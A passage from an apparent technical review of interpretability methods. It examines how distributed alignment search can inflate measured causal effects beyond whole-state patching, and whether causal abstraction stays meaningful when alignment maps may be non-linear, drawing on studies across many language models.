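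If all the input pairs share the same gradient direction, the largest effect available to a single direction depends only on the angle θ between the gradient and the average change in the state:

largest effect ÷ whole-state effect = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 when the angle is zero, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.3 at 79.7 degrees, the angle in the example. The best direction lies halfway between the average change and the gradient, and either of those directions alone gives exactly the whole-state effect. At the last state, tasks with two possible answers come close to meeting the condition. Across such tasks in thirteen language models, the median angle was also 79.7 degrees, so a learned direction can have a much larger effect than the whole state in these networks.

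### What the objective rewards

How far a learned effect exceeds the network's own depends on the training objective. DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, which falls as the target answer becomes more probable. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on the source input, a swap that reproduced this exactly would have a loss of 0.22, while one that raised the probability to 0.99 would have a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favours a swap that makes the model more confident than it is on the source input. Tigges and colleagues trained their DAS direction to maximise the difference between two answers' scores, which has no upper limit.

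A squared error can set a target instead:

loss = (effect of the swap − total effect)²

This loss is smallest when the swap changes the answer as much as replacing the input does, and it rises if the swap has a larger effect. Methods such as probes and the difference between two groups' average states choose a direction without measuring its effect on the output, so their training does not favor directions with a larger effect than the whole state.

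### Results at the last state

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Their 90 tasks covered grammar, sentiment, facts and names, and gave 1,168 usable task-model pairs. For each pair, they trained a single DAS direction at the last state with several objectives, starting each objective from the same random directions.

| Objective | Effect of the learned direction, where 1 is the total effect |
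|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Median of 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model |
| Squared error | Median distance of 3 percent from 1 |
| Matching the source's output distribution | Median of 0.91 to 1.06, depending on the model |

With cross-entropy, the direction's effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. The excess persisted in subspaces of up to 64 dimensions.

Another explanation is that the two inputs differ in a second feature that pushes the answer the other way, and that DAS isolates the first feature from it. This is possible in CausalGym's agreement tasks, because the subject's noun can change along with its number, as in "senators" and "minister". When six of these tasks were rebuilt so that only the number changed, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the cause, but not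 some other property that always accompanies plural forms.

Testing on new inputs did not solve the problem either, because a direction can exaggerate the effect on every input in the same way. On a task about names, the effect of the DAS direction exceeded the total effect on unseen sentence templates in all 13 models tested. The excess often disappeared on sentences with a different grammatical construction, but the median effect there fell to 0.45, so the direction no longer reproduced the network's own effect.

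Cross-entropy fell short in some cases that the theory helps to explain. In sentences where the base answer was "ever", the models gave that word a probability below 1 percent. Lowering it further would have increased the log odds but hardly changed the loss, so the training signal for doing so was weak. In the names task with twenty different names, the gradient differed so much between pairs that no single direction reached the total effect. DAS exceeded the total effect there too once it had 16 dimensions.

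### Results at inner layers

A single token position at an inner layer usually carries only part of the total effect, so the whole-state effect has to be measured at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at 18,221 sites in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 sites (90 percent), with a median excess of 0.14 of the total effect. Whole-state patching might look weak at one position because the network needs two positions together. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measured how much each site added when swapped along with one other part of the sentence, and used the larger of this and the single-site effect as the reference. DAS still exceeded it at 15,998 sites.

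Much of DAS's excess effect came through attention. In a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing "cherished" with "hated" was one of two changes that made the review negative. At layer 10, copying the verb's whole state moved the answer by 0.09 of the total effect, while swapping the DAS direction moved it by 0.86. Swapping the DAS direction made later attention heads put more weight on the verb. Holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run reduced the direction's effect to 0.09. Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58 percent of DAS's excess but kept 90 percent of the whole-state effect.

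At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not. These unmodified networks may contain hidden pathways at those sites, like the ones other researchers have deliberately planted in models. Most of the effects were small, with a median of 0.04 of the total and 90% below 0.43.

The choice of target also matters more at inner layers. With a squared error aimed at the total effect, the learned effect still exceeded the whole-state effect by a median of 0.09, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy, because the loss trained a site that carries part of the signal to produce all of it. When the loss was aimed at each site's own whole-state effect, the learned effects were close to that value. This confirms that the excess depends on the objective, but it doesn't show that the new direction isolates the variable, since the training target fixed the size of the effect.

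### CausalGym and the sentiment direction again

CausalGym had already tested DAS with a version of the control tasks used for probes. The paper replaced answers such as "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give", then subtracted the control scores from the original ones. In Pythia-1b, this reduced DAS's score from 10.74 to 3.34, below the probe's 4.24 and the whole state's 4.29. As in the Alpaca study, DAS found effects in an untrained model. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage came from access to the model's outputs during training.

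The re-analysis in *Whose Effect Is It?* found that the released code passed the token positions of the base and source inputs in the wrong order. On 19 of the 29 tasks, the two sentences can have different numbers of tokens, so some swaps used the wrong token. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code and re-ran those tasks on five models. The difference between group averages rose from 58–78 percent of the whole-state score to 96–98 percent, and probes rose to 96–100 percent. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state. These two simple methods therefore come close to reproducing what the network does, and most of DAS's advantage over them is an effect beyond that of swapping the whole state.

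The re-analysis supports part of Arora and colleagues' account of how information moves. In a sentence such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" allows "any" as the next word. They had traced this information in Pythia-1b from "that" to "has" and then to the main verb, and whole-state patching follows the same path. But at "No" in layers 6 to 8, DAS had 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while whole-state patching had at most 0.06 times the total effect. A researcher using only the DAS results would think that the network still relied on "No" after the information had moved to later words.

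The sentiment result is less certain than its score suggests. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the original code on seven models and got 114.7 percent for Pythia-1.4b, with an uncertainty range of 85 to 137 percent. The range included 100 percent for six models and was entirely below it for one. Each test set had only 22 to 28 prompts. The highest score was 198.8 percent, for Pythia-410m. Its range included 100 percent only because of a small-sample correction that the researchers chose after seeing their first result for that model.

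### Matching the whole output distribution

Concept DAS (CDAS) uses the same kind of swap as DAS but trains towards a different target. Bao (2026) explains in *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* that a question such as which country New York is in has several acceptable answers, including "the U.S." and "America". Training towards one fixed label can push the model away from the wording it would normally choose. CDAS instead minimises the difference between the model's output distribution after the swap and its output distribution on the source input, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

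This target works only if the source's output is what the swap should produce. In a multiple-choice question, a swap that copies only the position of the right answer should produce a letter from the base question. If that letter isn't an option in the source question, the model gives it almost no probability there, so training gets no useful signal. DAS avoids this because the researcher supplies the correct letter as a label.

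Bao tested CDAS on the MIB benchmark in Gemma-2-2B. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy, averaged over layers, in percent:

| Variable | CDAS | DAS | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, colour questions | 89 | 95 | 61 |
| Answer letter, science questions | 93 | 88 | 63 |
| Answer position, colour questions | 63 | 77 | 44 |
| Answer position, science questions | 42 | 76 | 43 |
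| Carry in addition | 27 | 31 | 29 |

CDAS did about as well as DAS on the letter, the model's output, but worse on the position, an intermediate step. Bao and colleagues first presented CDAS as a way to locate variables, but discussions with reviewers led them to reclassify it as a steering method. For steering, the source prompt includes an instruction to express a concept, and training transfers the effect of that instruction to a vector. They report that CDAS steers models effectively while preserving their general abilities.

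The medians at the last state make matching distributions look more reliable at limiting the excess than it is, since individual results there ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times the total effect. At inner layers, CDAS also changed the answer at 3,720 sites where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, because it was trained to match the output of the full source run rather than what the site contributed.

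### A check for reporting learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report three things with every learned effect:

1. The whole-state effect at the same site, including the larger value if the site does more in combination with another part of the sentence, with an uncertainty range.
2. The learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, the excess is not extra evidence about the site.
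3. Whether the reference is clearly above zero. If it isn't, the learned effect is not evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the swap with later attention weights held fixed. Once the researcher has chosen which part of the sentence to combine with the site, the check takes at most five model runs per test pair. It works with a direction from any method. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of the total. The first three rows use the film review, and the last uses the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

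| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Learned effect, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Verb, layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | None | 0.43 |

Only the first row passes. The second and third rows both show an excess, but only the excess at the verb depends on attention. At the last state, no attention remains to change, so the excess comes entirely from the choice of direction.

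### Where the analysis stops applying

The additivity result depends on the first-order approximation, which worked well at the last state of most models. Its median error in estimating the whole-state effect there was 0.05 to 3.8 percent, depending on the model. It worked less well in Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final scores through a curve that flattens large values. In 47 of 71 tasks, the best direction's effect exceeded the predicted maximum, but this never happened when the researchers removed the curve. At inner layers, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly by changing attention, which responds non-linearly to its inputs. The reporting check doesn't rely on the approximation, because it compares measured effects.

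Effects are also guaranteed to add up only when the subspaces are perpendicular, so the effects of individual sparse autoencoder features, or of features from a non-linear map, may not add up to the whole. The measurements cover base models, and most inner-layer measurements come from models with at most 1 billion parameters. The reference leaves out any effect that the network produces only by combining three or more parts of a sentence.

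The check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction carries the right variable. The GPT-2 direction with the 141 percent effect would fail it, but Makelov and colleagues had separate evidence that the direction was close to one that the later attention heads read. Failing the check is a reason to disregard the excess effect, but not to dismiss the direction.

Whole-state patching is also a suitable comparison only when the swap should produce the source's answer, as in all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks. When the aim is to copy only an intermediate variable, such as the carry in an addition, a method that isolates that variable should produce the predicted answer more often than whole-state patching does. So DAS's higher accuracy on variables such as the answer's position is not by itself a sign of inflation.

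## Does causal abstraction still say anything if the encoding may be non-linear?

The definition of causal abstraction requires only that the alignment map be invertible, so a feature doesn't have to be a direction or a flat subspace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) restricts the map to rotations. Without this restriction, researchers can align almost any network with any algorithm for the same task, so a successful alignment is no evidence about how the network reaches its answers.

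### What each kind of map assumes

Researchers use three broad kinds of map, and each depends on a guess about how networks store information. Swapping neurons without changing the coordinates assumes each variable has its own neurons. Rotating the state first assumes each variable has its own linear subspace. Allowing any invertible function assumes only that the information is somewhere in the state.

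A practical argument for rotations is that every part of a transformer layer reads the residual stream through a linear projection, so later layers can easily use a variable that has its own subspace. But the layers also contain non-linear steps, which could decode a variable stored in another way.

### Evidence for other encodings

The clearest counterexample to linear encoding comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a single running state. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences and found "onion representations", in which each symbol has its own direction and the symbol's position in the sequence sets the order of magnitude of the vector along that direction.

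Suppose the symbol A has the direction (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first symbol's vector by 1, the second's by 0.1 and the third's by 0.01.

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A B A | (1.01, 0.10) |
| A A B | (1.10, 0.01) |
| A A A | (1.11, 0.00) |

Copying only the second symbol from "A A B" into "A B A" should produce the state for "A A A". But changing the second symbol and changing the third both move the state along the same line, by different amounts. Swapping the value along that line therefore copies both symbols, and no other subspace separates them. The sequence can still be recovered, because the largest component gives the first symbol and subtracting it exposes the next.

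The evidence for non-linear encoding is weaker in language models. Joshua Engels and colleagues found features that need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, and other researchers found that language models place numbers on a helix. So not every feature is a single direction, but DAS can still swap a circle if its subspace has at least two dimensions. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that the linear representation hypothesis is about whether features add and scale, not about how many dimensions they have.

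A variable can also look non-linearly encoded because the researcher has described it badly. The Othello network seemed to encode the board non-linearly until researchers described the pieces as "mine" and "theirs". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would miss such a case.

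### Why some map always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. No two inputs produce the same state at any layer. The researchers proved that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely meets this condition, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
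3. At every layer, there is some state that makes the network give each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

The third condition can fail in language models because some have tokens they can never rank first, but this seems to be rare in practice.

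The proof builds the map like a lookup table. In the earlier addition example, suppose 17 + 25 is the first input on the list and 30 + 47 is the second. The map gives their states the codes (1, 1) and (2, 2), so either coordinate alone identifies the input. The researcher then declares that the first coordinate stands for the carry of the input it identifies.

Copying the first coordinate from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 gives the code (2, 1). No input produces this code, so the researcher can choose which state it translates back to. The code is enough to work out the algorithm's prediction, because input 2 has a carry of 0, and 17 + 25 with a carry of 0 gives 32. The researcher picks a state from which the network answers 32. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists.

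The map must remain invertible, so it can't use the same state twice. It never has to, because a small enough change to a suitable state leaves the network's answer the same. Each answer therefore has a continuous region of suitable states, which no list of codes can use up. If the algorithm has variables at several layers, the proof repeats the construction at each layer and uses the spare coordinates to preserve earlier information.

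Every swap now gives the predicted answer, and the same method works for an algorithm with quite different variables. It requires only that the network have distinct states for distinct inputs and a way to produce each answer. All the information about the algorithm comes from the map, which need not be smooth and so can give unrelated codes to two almost identical states.

### Training flexible maps

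The theorem doesn't establish whether training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tested this with reversible neural networks, which are flexible but always invertible. Each layer splits its input into two parts and adds a function of one part to the other, so subtracting the same function undoes the step. More layers or wider layers make the map more complex.

The first test used the hierarchical-equality task from the original DAS experiments. With rotations, the variables for the two equalities again became much harder to swap in the last layer. With the non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to perfect at every layer. The later layers evidently still contain enough information to separate the equalities, but in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. The original conclusion about where the network represents the equalities thus depends on assuming the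 encoding is linear.

The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80 percent in a randomly initialised network. An untrained network doesn't solve the task, so the fifth condition fails and the theorem doesn't predict this result. As training progressed, increasingly simple maps reached high IIA.

The second task used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the high-level causal model had a single variable for the position of the repeated name. The researchers trained maps on a million swaps at the middle layer of four Pythia language models, which have 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn to do this task. Yet the non-linear maps aligned all four with the causal model almost perfectly, even before the language models were trained.

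The 410-million-parameter model learned the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA throughout training, including at the start. Maps with one or two layers reached near-perfect IIA only later. The IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to conclude that the model encodes the variable linearly, but they could not justify this formally. The IIA of rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

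The experiment did not always produce near-perfect scores. When the researchers repeated it with five differently initialised versions of the 410-million-parameter model, they couldn't find an alignment for one of them, possibly because they had not tuned the training enough. The accuracy of the non-linear maps could also stay low for thousands of training steps before rising suddenly.

### Does the map work on new inputs?

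Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, so its existence doesn't imply that a trained map will work on new inputs. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. The researchers then repeated the experiment with separate sets of names for training and testing:

| Pythia with 410 million parameters | Map | Names also seen in training | New names |
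|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Non-linear | Near-perfect | No working map found |
| Fully trained | Non-linear | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Fully trained | Rotation | High | Reasonably high |

Testing on new names distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, although testing on new sentences had not. The untrained model's map had probably learned something about the particular names, while the trained model's map could rely on a distinction that the model itself makes for any name. This is good evidence that the trained model represents the variable in some form. It does not show that the non-linear map describes how the model uses the variable, since a flexible map could still link a real distinction to an unrelated way of changing the answer.

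In the hierarchical-equality task, a map exists in theory but is hard to learn. Even the non-linear map scored only about 50 percent, the chance rate, when the variable was the identity of the first object. The network did seem to keep the information, since Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same state among 1.28 million samples. But it had moved inputs with the same two equalities very close together. In the first layer, the smallest distance between such inputs was about a twentieth of the smallest distance between inputs that differed in an equality. The map could memorise 1,000 training examples, reaching 99 percent on them, but when trained on 1.28 million it couldn't exceed 55 percent even on the training data.

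### Implementation and explanation

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before neural networks became common. One early account held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's steps. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that almost any object would then perform almost any computation, because the mapping can be chosen freely. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also match the causal relations between the system's parts. The 2025 theorem makes Putnam and Searle's objection harder to answer, because its maps respect causal relations and still fit every algorithm.

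Geiger and colleagues accept the result but deny that it undermines causal abstraction. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm if, after a change of coordinates from some allowed set of maps, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. If every map is allowed, the claim that a network implements an algorithm is weak but not empty. Even with a contrived map, a researcher can tell which changes to the network will produce each effect in the algorithm, and can change one variable without disturbing the others. That is nearly all a researcher needs if they only want to control one fixed network on one fixed set of inputs.

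Researchers usually want more than this, because they see only a sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict the rest, including what the network will do after further training or on new versions of the task. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A map that merely memorised the child's answers would give no reason to expect this. On their account, a true claim about implementation explains behaviour well only if the features it identifies are ones the system itself uses to handle new cases.

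There is some evidence that linear features can pass this test. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how well models would perform on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. The variables helped in cases where other prediction methods could fail.

The same argument affects what it means for part of a network to represent something. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria: the part must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to get the property wrong. The third criterion is hard to apply when the map is very flexible. Suppose a network usually compares two faces correctly but treats one pair of different faces as the same. A detailed enough algorithm could include this exception and match the network perfectly,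 so nothing would count as a mistake. To say that the network misrepresents those faces, a researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

This defence doesn't solve the problem, because researchers still have to choose which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the kind of system and task. The difficulty of learning contrived maps, which they also cite, is a poor safeguard. The maps for the first object's identity were hard to learn, but those for the equalities and the repeated name were not, even in untrained networks.

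### The same dispute about probes

Researchers had already argued about how complex a probe should be. A simple probe can miss information that a network stores in a complicated way, while a complex one can learn the task itself. The control tasks described earlier, which give words random labels, were one response. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead of a single score. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how few bits a probe needs to encode the labels given the states, which penalises a probe that needs many parameters or examples. Sutter and colleagues point out that the field never settled the question.

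An unrestricted alignment map is at least as hard to interpret as an unrestricted probe, even though an intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The map reads from the state, as a probe does, but it also determines what to write back, so it can exploit any state that makes the later layers give the desired answer. The organisers of the shared task based on the MIB benchmark raised a similar worry about flexible methods for locating variables.

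### Several algorithms for one network

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several subspaces of it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A network stores two numbers, *x* and *y*, in separate coordinates and outputs *x* + *y*. One algorithm stores *x* and *y* and then adds them. Another stores their sum and their difference and outputs the sum. Take (2, 3) as the base state and (4, 6) as the source state:

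| Variable copied from the source | New state | Network's answer | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | (4, 3) | 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Sum | (4.5, 5.5) | 10 | 10 |
| Difference | (1.5, 3.5) | 5 | 5 |

Both algorithms pass the interchange intervention test for every base and source, and the second needs only a 45-degree rotation. So we can't tell from a perfect IIA whether the network "really" stores the two numbers or their sum and difference. Other evidence might settle it, such as which combination the earlier layers write.

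Linear maps can still rule out algorithms. Sutter and colleagues trained a network on a logical rule about three equalities, P, Q and R. Two algorithms can compute this rule. One computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" and accepts if either holds. The other computes "P or R" and accepts if both that and Q hold. A rotation, which is a linear map, fitted the second algorithm better, especially in later layers, where accuracy for the first fell towards 50 percent.

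### Which changes of coordinates keep the meaning

Some non-linear changes of coordinates preserve causal abstractions. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a state already divided into blocks of coordinates, one for each high-level variable. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it applies an invertible function, however non-linear, to each block separately and then optionally rearranges the coordinates. The guarantee fails when a change mixes information from different blocks.

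Geiger and colleagues discuss a case of such mixing. Suppose a network for the hierarchical-equality task stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but never computes whether the second pair matches. A researcher can recover the missing variable, because the second pair matches exactly when the two stored values are equal. This gives an invertible map to the algorithm with two equalities. But setting the second equality to "match" now means copying the first stored value into the answer, rather than setting the answer to a fixed value. Zaghw and colleagues use a similar example with two binary variables. The original and converted models still agree under corresponding interventions, but no separate part of the original state holds the second equality.

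The theorem covers only exact abstractions without randomness, and it assumes the correct blocks are known, whereas finding them is the hard part for language models. It also guarantees only that a change that mixes blocks will break at least one abstraction, so such a change may still preserve a particular one. Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the result with small autoencoders trained on synthetic data, after excluding six that reconstructed the data poorly. They translated an edit to one block in a reference autoencoder into edits to four other autoencoders. The normalised error in the outputs was at most 1.2 percent, compared with about 0.8 percent for ordinary reconstruction.

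### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If many algorithms fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they approximate this with a score called congruity:

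1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task.
2. Measure how well a linear function can convert one network's states into another's.
3. Check whether a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.

Congruity is 1 if its own variant is closer about half the time, since the comparison then can't distinguish the networks, and 0 if its own variant is always closer.

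They first built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different mechanisms in the two families, although two of the smaller Pythia models scored higher than expected against GPT-2 models.

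Congruity doesn't require proposing an algorithm, but it still requires restricting the alignment maps. Sun and Toneva note that if every alignment is allowed, every network counts as an implementation of every interpretation, which makes equivalence useless. Their similarity measure is also linear, so two networks that use the same algorithm with differently curved encodings could look unrelated.

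### Controls for a flexible map

A researcher who uses a non-linear map can train the same kind of map, with the same data and settings, on an untrained copy of the network. If scores are high on both networks, the map itself probably supplies much of the algorithm. The Alpaca study showed that rotations need this control too.

The test inputs should differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised. For sentences about people, this means new names as well as new sentences. For addition, it would mean numbers that never appeared in training.

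It also helps to report scores for a range of maps, from rotations to deep non-linear ones, alongside the network's own accuracy. A high score reached only with the deepest map is weaker evidence than one a rotation nearly matches. If the network can't do the task, as with the two smallest Pythia models, a high score can't be evidence of how the network solves it.

Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding. Cases like the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which rotations fail to locate, are harder. A flexible map would probably find something there whether or not the model encodes the carry, so its score would be weak evidence without controls.
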